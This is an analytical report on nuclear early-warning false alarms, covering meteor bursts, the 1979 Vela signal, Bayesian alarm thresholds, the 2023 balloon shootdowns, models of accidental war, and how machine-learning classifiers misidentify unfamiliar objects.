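On 6 June 2002, American warning satellites detected a large flash over the Mediterranean, between Crete and Libya. India and Pakistan, which both had nuclear weapons, were close to war at the time. They had kept troops massed along their border since an attack on India's parliament the previous December.

SpaceNews put the energy of the fireball over the Mediterranean on 6 June 2002 at 12 kilotons and reported that US officials quickly identified it as a meteor. *Fireball on 6 July 2002 over the Mediterranean Sea is a fragment* (Churyumov, Kruchinenko and colleagues, 2015), whose title gives the date a month late, cites a later estimate of 26 kilotons from a 2002 paper in *Nature*. The Hiroshima bomb's yield, about 15 kilotons, is between the two estimates.

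They also use a speed of 20.3 kilometres per second. With an energy of 26 kilotons, that implies a mass of about 500 tonnes. A ball of that mass would be 10 metres across if it were as dense as water, or 6 to 7 metres if it were solid rock. Both sizes fit the estimate of 5 to 10 metres that Brigadier General Simon Worden of US Space Command gave at the time. Churyumov and colleagues conclude that the object was a piece of a comet, but they assumed the density of water in their calculation, so the case for a comet is weak.

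Worden made the event famous in a speech that July, *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* (2002). He asked his audience to imagine the same flash a few hours earlier, over Delhi or Islamabad. He said that neither country had sensors that could tell an asteroid from a nuclear explosion, and that the panic might have started a nuclear war. In October he repeated the argument to Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), but added "to our knowledge" to the claim about sensors. He said he was speaking as a scientist and not for the Defense Department.

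His geography is right for Islamabad, which is at almost the same latitude as the flash and 52 degrees further east, so the Earth's rotation would have put the city under the meteor about three and a half hours earlier. But Delhi is about 600 kilometres too far south.

The rest is Worden's judgement about a hypothetical event. Neither country is known to have reacted to the real flash, and he gave no evidence about how either would have assessed a flash overhead. A meteor of this size normally bursts tens of kilometres up, and Worden expected only minor damage to a ship directly below. Leaders in Islamabad would soon have learned that the city had not been destroyed. That might have calmed them, but it wouldn't have ruled out a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and frightened commanders might not have waited to find out what had caused the flash.

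Later meteors over nuclear-armed countries caused no known nuclear alert. A 440-kiloton meteor explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. In December 2020, a meteor exploded over western China with a force of 9.5 kilotons while Chinese and Indian troops faced each other in the Himalayas. These cases are only mildly reassuring, because Russia has its own warning satellites and neither country was as close to war as India and Pakistan had been.

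Worden wanted the United States to tell other governments about such flashes sooner. Releasing the data took several weeks because they came from secret warning systems. He proposed a clearing house with fewer than 10 additional staff. David Morrison, a NASA scientist whose comments accompany Worden's speech, supported faster release but objected to calling the clearing house a warning centre, since it would report explosions that had already happened. He also suspected that two other twentieth-century impacts Worden had mentioned were spurious.

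Secrecy has been less of an obstacle since the US Space Force released decades of fireball records in 2022. But *Fireball and Bolide Data*, the public catalogue from NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, carries a notice that its data are not in real time and omit some fireballs. A government without its own sensors could not rely on it during a crisis.

Since 2008, astronomers using telescopes have discovered a few small asteroids hours before impact. Chow and Brown cite a forecast that the Rubin Observatory will find one or two such asteroids a year, out of the 35 to 40 objects between 1 and 20 metres across that hit the Earth each year.

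### How often such bursts happen

Immediately after comparing the Mediterranean flash to Hiroshima, Worden told Congress that American satellites recorded about 30 "such bursts" a year. A listener could easily have concluded that 30 Hiroshima-sized explosions occurred each year. His figure is about right for all the bursts the satellites report, but nearly all of them are much smaller than the Hiroshima explosion.

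Science News' *Bursting in Air* reports about 300 fireballs between February 1994 and September 2002, or 35 a year. *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (2026) counts 372 from 2015 to 2024, or 37 a year. The sensors detect impacts above about 0.05 kilotons, usually from objects more than a metre across.

*Observation of metre-scale impactors by the Desert Fireball Network* (2018) found that bursts above 0.1 kilotons averaged 19 a year before September 2002 and 26 or 27 a year afterwards. The count probably rose because the satellites began to cover more of the Earth, not because more asteroids arrived. Even the later count is incomplete, as it leaves out the asteroid 2014 AA, which hit the Atlantic with an energy of about 0.4 kilotons.

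Larger bursts are rare. Only three in the catalogue for 2025 exceeded the 1.1 kilotons of the Cape Cod Bay meteor. *Study reduces risks of asteroid impact* (Foust, 2002) reports an estimate of one five-kiloton burst a year. US sensors recorded 14 impactors about 10 metres across from 1994 to 2024, or about one every two years, according to *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025).

Infrasound suggests a higher rate. Silber, ReVelle and colleagues (2009) used old Air Force recordings to estimate that the yearly number of impacts with at least E kilotons of energy is

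N = 4.5 × E^−0.6

which gives one a year at 12 kilotons. For objects 5 to 20 metres across, their counts were up to ten times as high as those from telescopes and satellites, and they could not say why. A burst as large as the Mediterranean one therefore probably happens somewhere every year or every few years, usually over an ocean.

### Automatic detection

Software searches for fireballs in data from American weather satellites, whose lightning sensors also detect meteors. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (2021) describes a machine-learning system that picks out possible fireballs for people to check. Lightning is an obvious source of false detections, but many other flashes nearby often reveal the error.

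The developers expected many of the bolides listed on their website to be false positives. They rated their confidence in each detection as low, medium or high and left numerical probabilities for later work, so there is no measured false-positive rate to compare with a warning system's.

*BLADE* (Silber and Sawal, 2025) addresses a later stage of the problem with a program that smooths the record of a flash, finds the peaks that stand out from the noise, and classifies how the object broke up. Silber and Sawal developed the program on 124 flashes that other researchers had already matched to infrasound from bolides. The sample included no bombs or lightning, so it could not show how often the program would mistake something else for a meteor. They also point out that falling space debris can break up and release energy in much the same way as a natural object.

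### The Vela signal of September 1979

A real nuclear explosion can also be mistaken for something natural. The United States may have made this mistake after 22 September 1979, when the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The timing of the two flashes suggested a bomb of no more than about three kilotons. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, all from nuclear tests. No country admitted to a test this time, though many analysts suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help.

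President Carter's science adviser convened a panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In mid-1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear, but it could not rule out a test. The brightness readings of the second peak from the satellite's two bhangmeters differed more than they had in earlier tests, which could happen if the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments, which reflected sunlight into the sensors as they drifted past. Such a collision is quite different from an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere.

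Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer challenged this explanation in 2017 in the journal *Science & Global Security*. They pointed out that the panel offered no model of how fragments could reproduce the signal. They also found that the bhangmeters had disagreed during the second peak of every confirmed explosion, although the disagreement started later in the flash than in 1979. They examined the other evidence in a second article in 2018.

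| Evidence | For a nuclear test | Against, or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Double flash | It had the shape and timing of a small nuclear explosion | The two sensors disagreed unusually early in the second peak |
| Underwater sound | The US Naval Research Laboratory linked signals to an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands | Most of the data are still secret |
| Upper atmosphere | The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a wave from a plausible direction | Natural disturbances can produce similar waves |
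| Radioactive debris | Some Australian sheep had iodine-131 in their thyroids | American aircraft collected no debris |

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the iodine in the sheep must have been fresh. De Geer and Wright calculated that wind could have carried fallout from the suspected site to where the sheep grazed, and that rain could have brought it down there. A speck of dust hitting a satellite does not easily explain a flash, a sound and fresh iodine that all fit the same place and date.

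A nuclear test is now the better explanation for the flash, but it has not been proven. Independent researchers still cannot check the underwater recordings, which may be the strongest evidence after the flash. Carter seems to have doubted the meteoroid explanation before his panel reported, since he wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb.

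## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

The double flashes that the Vela satellites had detected earlier all came from nuclear tests, so analysts had good reason to suspect another test in September 1979. Crews who watch for a nuclear missile attack, however, have had only false alarms, because no such attack has ever taken place. Their equipment may still be good, since even an excellent detector gives more false alarms than true ones when the event is rare enough.

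### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is under way once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

P(alarm | attack) is the chance that an attack sets off the alarm, and P(alarm | no attack) is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. P(attack) is the base rate, the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors.

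Suppose that an attack comes once a century on average, and officers judge the evidence in ten-minute windows. A century contains about 5.26 million windows, so the chance of an attack in any one of them is about 1.9 in ten million. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one window in 100,000, which is roughly one every two years. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of attacks and armed forces keep the performance of their sensors secret.

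Over 10,000 years, there would be 100 attacks, and 99 of them would set off the alarm. There would also be about 5,260 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 5,359 alarms, or about 1.8 per cent, would therefore be real.

This figure is easy to confuse with the detector's 99 per cent, which is the chance of an alarm given an attack. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* repeats the doubtful figure of 99.9 per cent certainty for the Moon alarm of 1960. To justify that much certainty at the base rate assumed here, the evidence would have to be about five billion times as likely to appear during an attack as at any other time.

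That comparison is called the likelihood ratio: the chance of the evidence if there is an attack, divided by its chance if there is not. For the detector in the example, it is 0.99/0.00001, or 99,000. Bayes' rule then takes a simpler form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack start at about 1 to 5.3 million, and the alarm raises them to about 1 to 53.

A detail of an alarm can also lower the odds of a real attack, as the small number of missiles did for Petrov in 1983. Suppose one real attack in 100 would open with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about that many. This detail then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02, which cuts the odds of an attack to a fiftieth of what they were. Petrov's reasoning was sound as long as he was right that an American attack would start with many missiles. It would have failed if the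 United States had opened with a small salvo aimed at Soviet leaders.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor also catches 99 per cent of attacks, and falsely confirms only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Its likelihood ratio is 990, so a confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, from 1:53 to about 19:1. When both sensors raise an alarm, the probability of an attack is therefore about 95 per cent. Over the same 10,000 years, the second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only about five of the 5,260 false alarms.

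This works only if the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Designers try to achieve this with sensors that rely on different physics, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. A sunlit cloud can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite, but a missile-warning radar should not register it as a warhead. The Moon has caused a false alarm on a radar, but it has no exhaust plume for an infrared satellite to detect.

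Two satellites of the same kind are less independent, although viewing from different directions helps. On Arms Control Wonk, Forden describes an American infrared image from November 2006 in which low clouds near the Earth's edge shone brightly because the Sun, the clouds and the satellite were almost in line. He suggests that a storm front moving across that part of the view could light up one thundercloud after another, which might look like a moving missile. Taking images more often also helps, because a natural pattern then has to match more points on a missile's path, but Forden advises against relying on that.

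If shared causes make the second sensor falsely confirm one false alarm in 10 instead of one in 1,000, the share of confirmed alarms that are real falls from 95 per cent to about 16 per cent. This can happen even with a good second sensor, if a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms come from something that always sets off the second one too. Adding a third sensor that is set off by the same things would leave the share at about 16 per cent.

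The most obvious shared cause is a real rocket. If a research rocket or a training missile were launched, a satellite would detect its plume and a radar would detect its body. Together they would confirm that a rocket was flying, but not that it was part of an attack. Sensors may also send their data through the same equipment. The faulty chip of June 1980 produced false missile counts without any sensor error, and Borning calls it "a grave oversight" that NORAD sent such messages without standard error detection. A radar crew may also be readier to accept a doubtful echo if they know that a satellite has just reported a launch.

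### Where to set the threshold

The false-alarm rate in the example is partly a choice. The table shows three settings for the first detector, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | About 53 a year | 0.02% |
| Middle | 99% | One every two years | 1.8% |
| High | 80% | One every 190 years | 60% |

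The high setting makes alarms much more believable, but misses one attack in five. Which setting is best depends on how much each error costs. If p is the chance of an attack given the evidence, reporting a threat has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

likelihood ratio > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

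The rule assigns no harm to correct answers. It requires stronger evidence for an alarm when attacks are rarer or false alarms are more harmful, and weaker evidence when misses are more harmful. Of the three settings in the table, the middle one is best if a miss is between about 270 and 580,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond. If the alarm only brings officers to the telephone, a false one does very little harm, and a detector whose alarms are 98 per cent false may still be worth having. If the response is to launch nuclear missiles, a false alarm starts the war that the system is meant to prevent. Even if starting that war were only as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, under the rule a launch would require the probability of a real attack to be above 50 per cent. One threshold cannot suit both responses, which is a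 good reason for the series of increasingly serious conferences that American command posts used around 1980.

### A threshold moved in public: February 2023

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The balloon had crossed Alaska, western Canada and much of the United States. According to *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025), it was more than 60 metres tall and carried a payload of about 450 kilograms. NORAD had never before shot down an object in defence of the continent.

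General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, discussed earlier balloons that no one had detected in real time at a briefing on 6 February. Erickson's summary, published with the transcript in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), lists four that approached or crossed the United States.

Radars missed earlier Chinese balloons partly because they filtered out slow-moving objects. VanHerck told reporters that radars use "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter (Air & Space Forces Magazine), which suited a search for missiles and jets. American analysts later found traces of the earlier flights in the data that had been filtered out (Central Florida Public Media, 2023).

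After 4 February, NORAD adjusted the gates to show more slow objects. Fighters then shot down an object off northern Alaska on 10 February, another over Canada's Yukon Territory on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. VanHerck gave heightened alertness as another reason for the run of detections, besides the adjusted gates.

These were not simple cases of mistaking a harmless object for a weapon. According to Task & Purpose, VanHerck and Melissa Dalton, a senior Pentagon official, said that none of the objects posed an active military threat, but that they might endanger civil aircraft and had been on course to pass near sensitive defence sites. NORAD's deputy commander told the House of Commons of Canada that the objects were not transmitting their positions or talking to air traffic control, but the same would be true of many harmless balloons. Within days, President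 Biden said the three were probably "tied to private companies, recreation, or research institutions" (WYSU, 2023).

The Yukon object may have been K9YO-15, a balloon belonging to a hobby club in Illinois. Scientific American describes it as about 80 centimetres wide, with a 10-gram payload and a cost of less than $15. It had been aloft for almost 124 days and was on its seventh trip around the world. It last transmitted its position early on 11 February, Universal Time, near Hagemeister Island in south-western Alaska, according to a club post quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2023). The balloon was then about 1,000 kilometres from the Yukon but was forecast to drift there. A balloon researcher tracking the flight told MPR News (2023) that he was 98 per cent certain the fighter had hit it. His evidence is the date, the forecast path and the lack of further transmissions. A NORAD spokesperson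 said only that the FBI had spoken to the club, and no government has confirmed the match.

The evidence about the Lake Huron object is better because the Pentagon released an infrared video of it in May 2026. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a roughly round object with a line hanging from it, which bursts like a balloon when the missile hits. A Canadian air force report had suggested that it was a weather balloon from Michigan. Police found a weather-equipment company's module on the shore, but they called its connection to the shootdown "uncertain" in an email quoted in CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron*.

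The least is known about the Alaskan object. Ground radar detected it on 9 February, and it was flying at 40,000 feet (about 12 kilometres), according to a Pentagon briefing transcribed in Rev's *Pentagon holds briefing after downing flying object over Alaska Transcript* (2023). Trevithick quotes a Canadian general calling one of the objects a "white balloon" belonging to "either research or a state actor". But the article places that object "off the coast of Whitehorse in Alaska", and Whitehorse is an inland city in the Yukon, so it is unclear which object he meant. Sean Kirkpatrick, a former head of the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, said in April 2026 that all three were balloons, but they were still officially unidentified that May.

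Bayes' rule makes this outcome unsurprising. Weather services alone release hundreds of balloons every day, while officials had disclosed only about five Chinese surveillance balloons over several years. Once NORAD stopped filtering out slow objects, nearly all the new tracks were bound to be harmless. The change was still reasonable, since NORAD had been missing real surveillance balloons, but it could now detect small, slow objects that it could not classify before firing. Their size was a useful clue. One of the Lake Huron pilots described the target as "so slow and so small" that it was hard to see, which would be an odd description of anything as large as the balloon of 4 February.

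### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

The discovery of one Chinese balloon made officials more likely to suspect the next object. A nuclear crisis similarly makes people more likely to believe a missile warning, because it raises the base rate of attack that they put into Bayes' rule.

Suppose intelligence officers believe there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack within the next 30 days. The chance in any ten-minute window is then about 2.3 in 100,000, some 120 times as high as before. With the first detector unchanged, the probability that an alarm is real rises from 1.8 per cent to about 70 per cent.

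That reasoning is valid if the 10 per cent rests on real evidence, such as reports that the other side is preparing its missiles, and if false alarms are no more frequent than usual. Both conditions are hard to meet in a crisis. Armed forces move aircraft, hold exercises and perhaps test missiles, all of which can cause false alarms. Operators may also lower the threshold for raising an alarm. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, the 70 per cent falls to about 19 per cent. It falls to the same figure if fear led the officers to overestimate the danger and the true chance of an attack that month was only 1 per cent.

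American procedures during the Cold War allowed for the base rate in a crude way. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so only one sensor had to give a positive sign. Blair saw a danger in this, because a second sensor would have to go wrong within minutes of the first to confirm a false alarm, but a crisis lasts for weeks and would "confirm" every false alarm in that time.

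During a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because sabotage or jamming might have caused it. Under that rule, a solar radio burst like the one in May 1967 could have counted as evidence of an attack. Russian procedures, as the same appendix describes them, allow a missile-attack signal based on radar alone, but the radar may then have to meet stricter criteria and track the objects for longer. This is a better way to rely on a single sensor because it requires a higher likelihood ratio.

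### Models of war by false alarm

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false alarms might lead to war. Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, studied what happens when a second false alarm arrives before officers have cleared the first, so that each seems to support the other. *Overlapping False Alarms* uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, with the alarms as customers and the command system as the only server.

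If there are λ alarms a year and each takes a time τ to clear, an average of λτ new alarms will arrive while one is open. The number of overlaps a year is therefore about

λ × λτ = λ²τ

Sennott counted 1,152 American conferences about possible threats from 1977 to 1984, or 144 a year. Reports suggested that an alarm took at least a minute to clear and that one had taken six, so she used the average of the two, 3.5 minutes. With these figures, alarms would overlap about once every seven years. The overlap rate depends on the square of the alarm rate, so twice as many alarms would produce four times as many overlaps.

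She used the same method to estimate how often a radar false alarm would begin while a satellite false alarm was still open. With 100 of each a year, that would happen about once every 15 years. She assumed that the alarms were independent, and noted that any clustering would make overlaps more common.

An overlap would still fall far short of a convincing picture of an attack, however. The two alarms would also have to indicate the same launch points and targets. Ground radars detect an intercontinental missile much later than satellites do, so a radar alarm within 3.5 minutes of the satellite's would come too early to fit, unless the missile seemed to come from a nearby submarine. Sennott also had no separate counts for satellites and radars, so the 100 of each is hypothetical. Her average of 144 conferences a year comes from yearly totals that ranged from 43 to 255 between 1977 and 1983.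 By her formula, an overlap would occur every 80 years at the lowest rate and every two years at the highest.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, considered a crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so their figure is not a yearly risk of war.

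In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate the yearly risk of inadvertent war, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together for a system to fail. A false alarm has to occur and reach the highest level of conference, and a leader has to decide to launch because of it. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a range.

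For false alarms, they used the American counts from 1977 to 1983 and assumed that the Russian system behaved in the same way. They put the most likely chance of a US-Russian crisis at 2 per cent a year, with a maximum of 6 per cent, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. In a crisis, an alarm that nobody had cleared in time could also reach the highest level. If alarms take an average of y minutes to clear and leaders have w minutes to decide, the share still open at the deadline is

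exp(−w/y)

If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, only 0.3 per cent would still be unresolved after 20 minutes, roughly the time American leaders would have in the model during an attack by intercontinental missiles. About 40 per cent would be unresolved after 3.25 minutes, the most likely time available in the model during an attack from submarines.

| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Median chance of war per year | Mean | 90% range |
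|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

These results come from a June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published article. In the preprint, the median risk in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed the other was doing so. It would fall to about 0.5 per cent if both took their forces off alert half the time.

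The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had only one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. They assumed at first that every probability of launch was equally likely, then updated with that case, which gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch after the next such alarm. For a crisis they had no cases, so the average stays at one in two. These figures reflect a lack of knowledge about leaders more than evidence about them, and they raise the estimated risk. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is perhaps the most obvious shortcoming of their method.

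The method uses the number of past alarms that did not reach the highest level to estimate the chance that an alarm will. If there had been fewer false alarms, there would be less evidence of restraint, so the estimated chance would be higher, which would cancel part of the benefit of having fewer alarms.

Other errors may have the opposite effect. The model leaves out many ways the system could fail, and it treats most of its inputs as unrelated. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on the ranges and trends than on any single figure. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers 14 routes to nuclear war, only some of which involve false alarms.

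The absence of an inadvertent war so far does little to test the estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, would rule out a yearly chance above about 8 per cent at the usual standard of statistical evidence. But if the yearly chance had been 2 per cent, there would still have been a 47 per cent chance of no such war in that period, and at 0.9 per cent it would have been 72 per cent. More recent counts of false alarms would improve one of the main inputs to the estimates, but NORAD stopped releasing such counts in the mid-1980s.

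## How do machine-learning classifiers handle objects they have not seen before?

The number of past false alarms is a poor guide to how a system will handle a new kind of object. The problem is worst for machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples instead of following limits that engineers set. An engineer who has thought of meteors can add a rule that nothing moving at 30 kilometres per second is a missile, but a classifier trained without examples of meteors would not necessarily learn such a rule.

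### From a signal to a set of probabilities

Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which take a list of numbers as input. These might be the strength and phase of the echo from each radar pulse, the position and brightness of a hot point at successive moments in an infrared track, or the brightness of every pixel in an image. The network has many layers, and each one multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the results. The next-to-last layer produces features, which are numbers that summarise whatever helped to separate the classes during training. The last layer turns the features into one score for each class.

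During training, software runs the network on labelled examples, often thousands of them, and adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores higher. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

where s_i is the score for class i and K is the number of classes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes radar detectors that produce probabilities of this kind. One class stands for clutter, the unwanted echoes from things like the ground and rain, and the others for types of target. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so an object that belongs to none of the classes still has 100 per cent divided among them.

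Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise only birds, aircraft and missiles, from speed alone (v, in kilometres per second). After training, its scores are 6 − 20v for a bird, 4 for an aircraft and 2v for a missile. These figures are invented, but the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Object | Speed (km/s) | Bird | Aircraft | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.02 | 83% | 17% | 0.3% |
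| Airliner | 0.25 | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| Missile | 5 | 0% | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| Meteor, absent from the training data | 30 | 0% | 0% | Over 99.999% |

The classifier labels all three familiar objects correctly. It also labels the meteor a missile, with higher confidence than it gives the real missile, because the missile score keeps rising with speed and no training example made it fall. Real networks use many more measurements, but in many common designs the scores also keep growing roughly linearly beyond the range of the training data. In those designs, high confidence about an unfamiliar object is a normal result of the arithmetic, not a malfunction.

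Softmax also discards any sign that an object fits every class badly. Scores of −94, 4 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of −194, −96 and −90, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

The simplest remedy is to report "unknown" whenever the highest probability is below some threshold, such as 90 per cent. In the example, this rule would reject the bird, which the classifier had identified correctly, and accept the meteor as a missile. A threshold catches objects that fall between known classes, but it misses those that lie far to one side of the boundary between them.

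Calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Engineers commonly do this by dividing all the scores by a fixed number, chosen using labelled examples. Dividing by two would lower the bird's 83 per cent to 66 and the missile's 99.75 per cent to 95, while the meteor would stay at almost 100 per cent. Engineers can only calibrate on objects they have, so the correction may not hold for other objects.

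Calibration also depends on how common each class is. If the engineers tested the classifier on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, a well-calibrated score of 99.75 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 400 in favour of a missile. Where aircraft outnumber missiles by a million to one, the same score means about a 0.04 per cent chance that the object is a missile.

### Training without real attacks

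No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so developers have to train classifiers on data from test flights, harmless traffic and simulations. A classifier that does well on simulated data may do badly on real signals.

The clearest public measurements of this loss come from experiments on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ground vehicles. SAR combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture. These experiments show how learned classifiers fail, but not how often a missile-warning classifier would. Much of the research uses MSTAR, a set of real SAR images of military vehicles taken in the 1990s, usually limited to ten vehicle types. Another dataset, SAMPLE, pairs real SAR images of military vehicles with simulated ones.

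In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor trained networks on 806 simulated images of ten vehicle types. They then tested the networks on real images of the same types, taken from a slightly steeper angle. Accuracy was between 11 and 26 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised accuracy to between 73 and 92 per cent, probably because the networks could no longer rely on fine details that the simulator got wrong. But the team found the best noise level by testing several on real images, which a developer with no recordings of a target could not do.

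These simulations were unusually realistic. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that SAMPLE's makers matched them to the real vehicles using detailed information that developers are unlikely to have in military operations. The loss could be larger for a foreign missile that nobody has examined closely.

A small amount of real training data helps a great deal. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) reports tests on an extended version of SAMPLE, in which a network trained only on simulated images correctly identified 43 per cent of real images of ten known vehicle types. Adding 250 real images to the training data, about 19 for each type used in training, doubled this to 86 per cent. This is encouraging for identifying aircraft or missiles that fly regularly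 in tests, but less helpful for a weapon that has never flown within range of the sensors.

### Learning the background instead of the object

If a network is trained on real recordings and every image of one vehicle comes from the same patch of grass, it can learn to recognise the grass. Researchers warned about this problem in MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles, as early as 2004.

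Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much networks rely on the vehicle itself when they identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. A network trained and tested on complete MSTAR images was 99.1 per cent accurate. When the middle of every image was blacked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, a network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time.

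A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings and was meant to be harder than MSTAR. The paper introducing it, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), argues that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that recognition is solved. Yet Shaya found the same shortcut in the newer dataset. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent with complete images and 63.3 per cent with the vehicles removed, while guessing would give 2.5 per cent.

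Classifiers that rely on the background become less accurate when the surroundings change. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent in the familiar scenes to 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Removing the background from both the training and test images, leaving only the vehicle, raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent. The background was therefore misleading the network, but it accounts for only part of the loss.

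More training on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 SAR images. It matched the ordinary network on complete images but scored about four to six percentage points higher with the vehicles removed, which suggests it relied more on the background. It scored only 16.8 per cent on the new scenes.

In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and images of ten other types from only one of those angles. The test used the angle missing from the training images of those ten types.

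| Gap between the two angles | Correct, when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle | Correct for the ten missing types, when the other 30 had them | Images of missing types given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

Giving the network better data about 30 types made it worse at recognising the other ten. Shaya suggests that it learned to associate how objects look from the new angle with the 30 types it was trained on at that angle. At the widest gap, it named one of those 30 types more often than the 75 per cent expected from random guessing.

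Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded the name the network chose and not the probability it assigned. A confidence threshold might have caught some of the errors. The network had also trained on the ten types from another angle, so they were not completely new. Shaya proposes having software send an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training example comes from a very different angle. This safeguard does not depend on the network, because a radar's operators know its viewing angle.

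### Can a classifier recognise that something is unfamiliar?

Several methods calculate a separate score for how unfamiliar an object is. Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for objects unlike the training data. They often judge these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

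The other measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at a threshold that gives 95 per cent true positives, but the definition of a positive varies between papers. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of known ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), it is a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as anomalies when the threshold detects 95 per cent of anomalies.

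A good AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms, because it averages performance over every possible threshold, while a working system uses only one. Operators also have to set that threshold before the unknown objects arrive. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, reports results for a threshold set in advance separately from results for one chosen using the test data.

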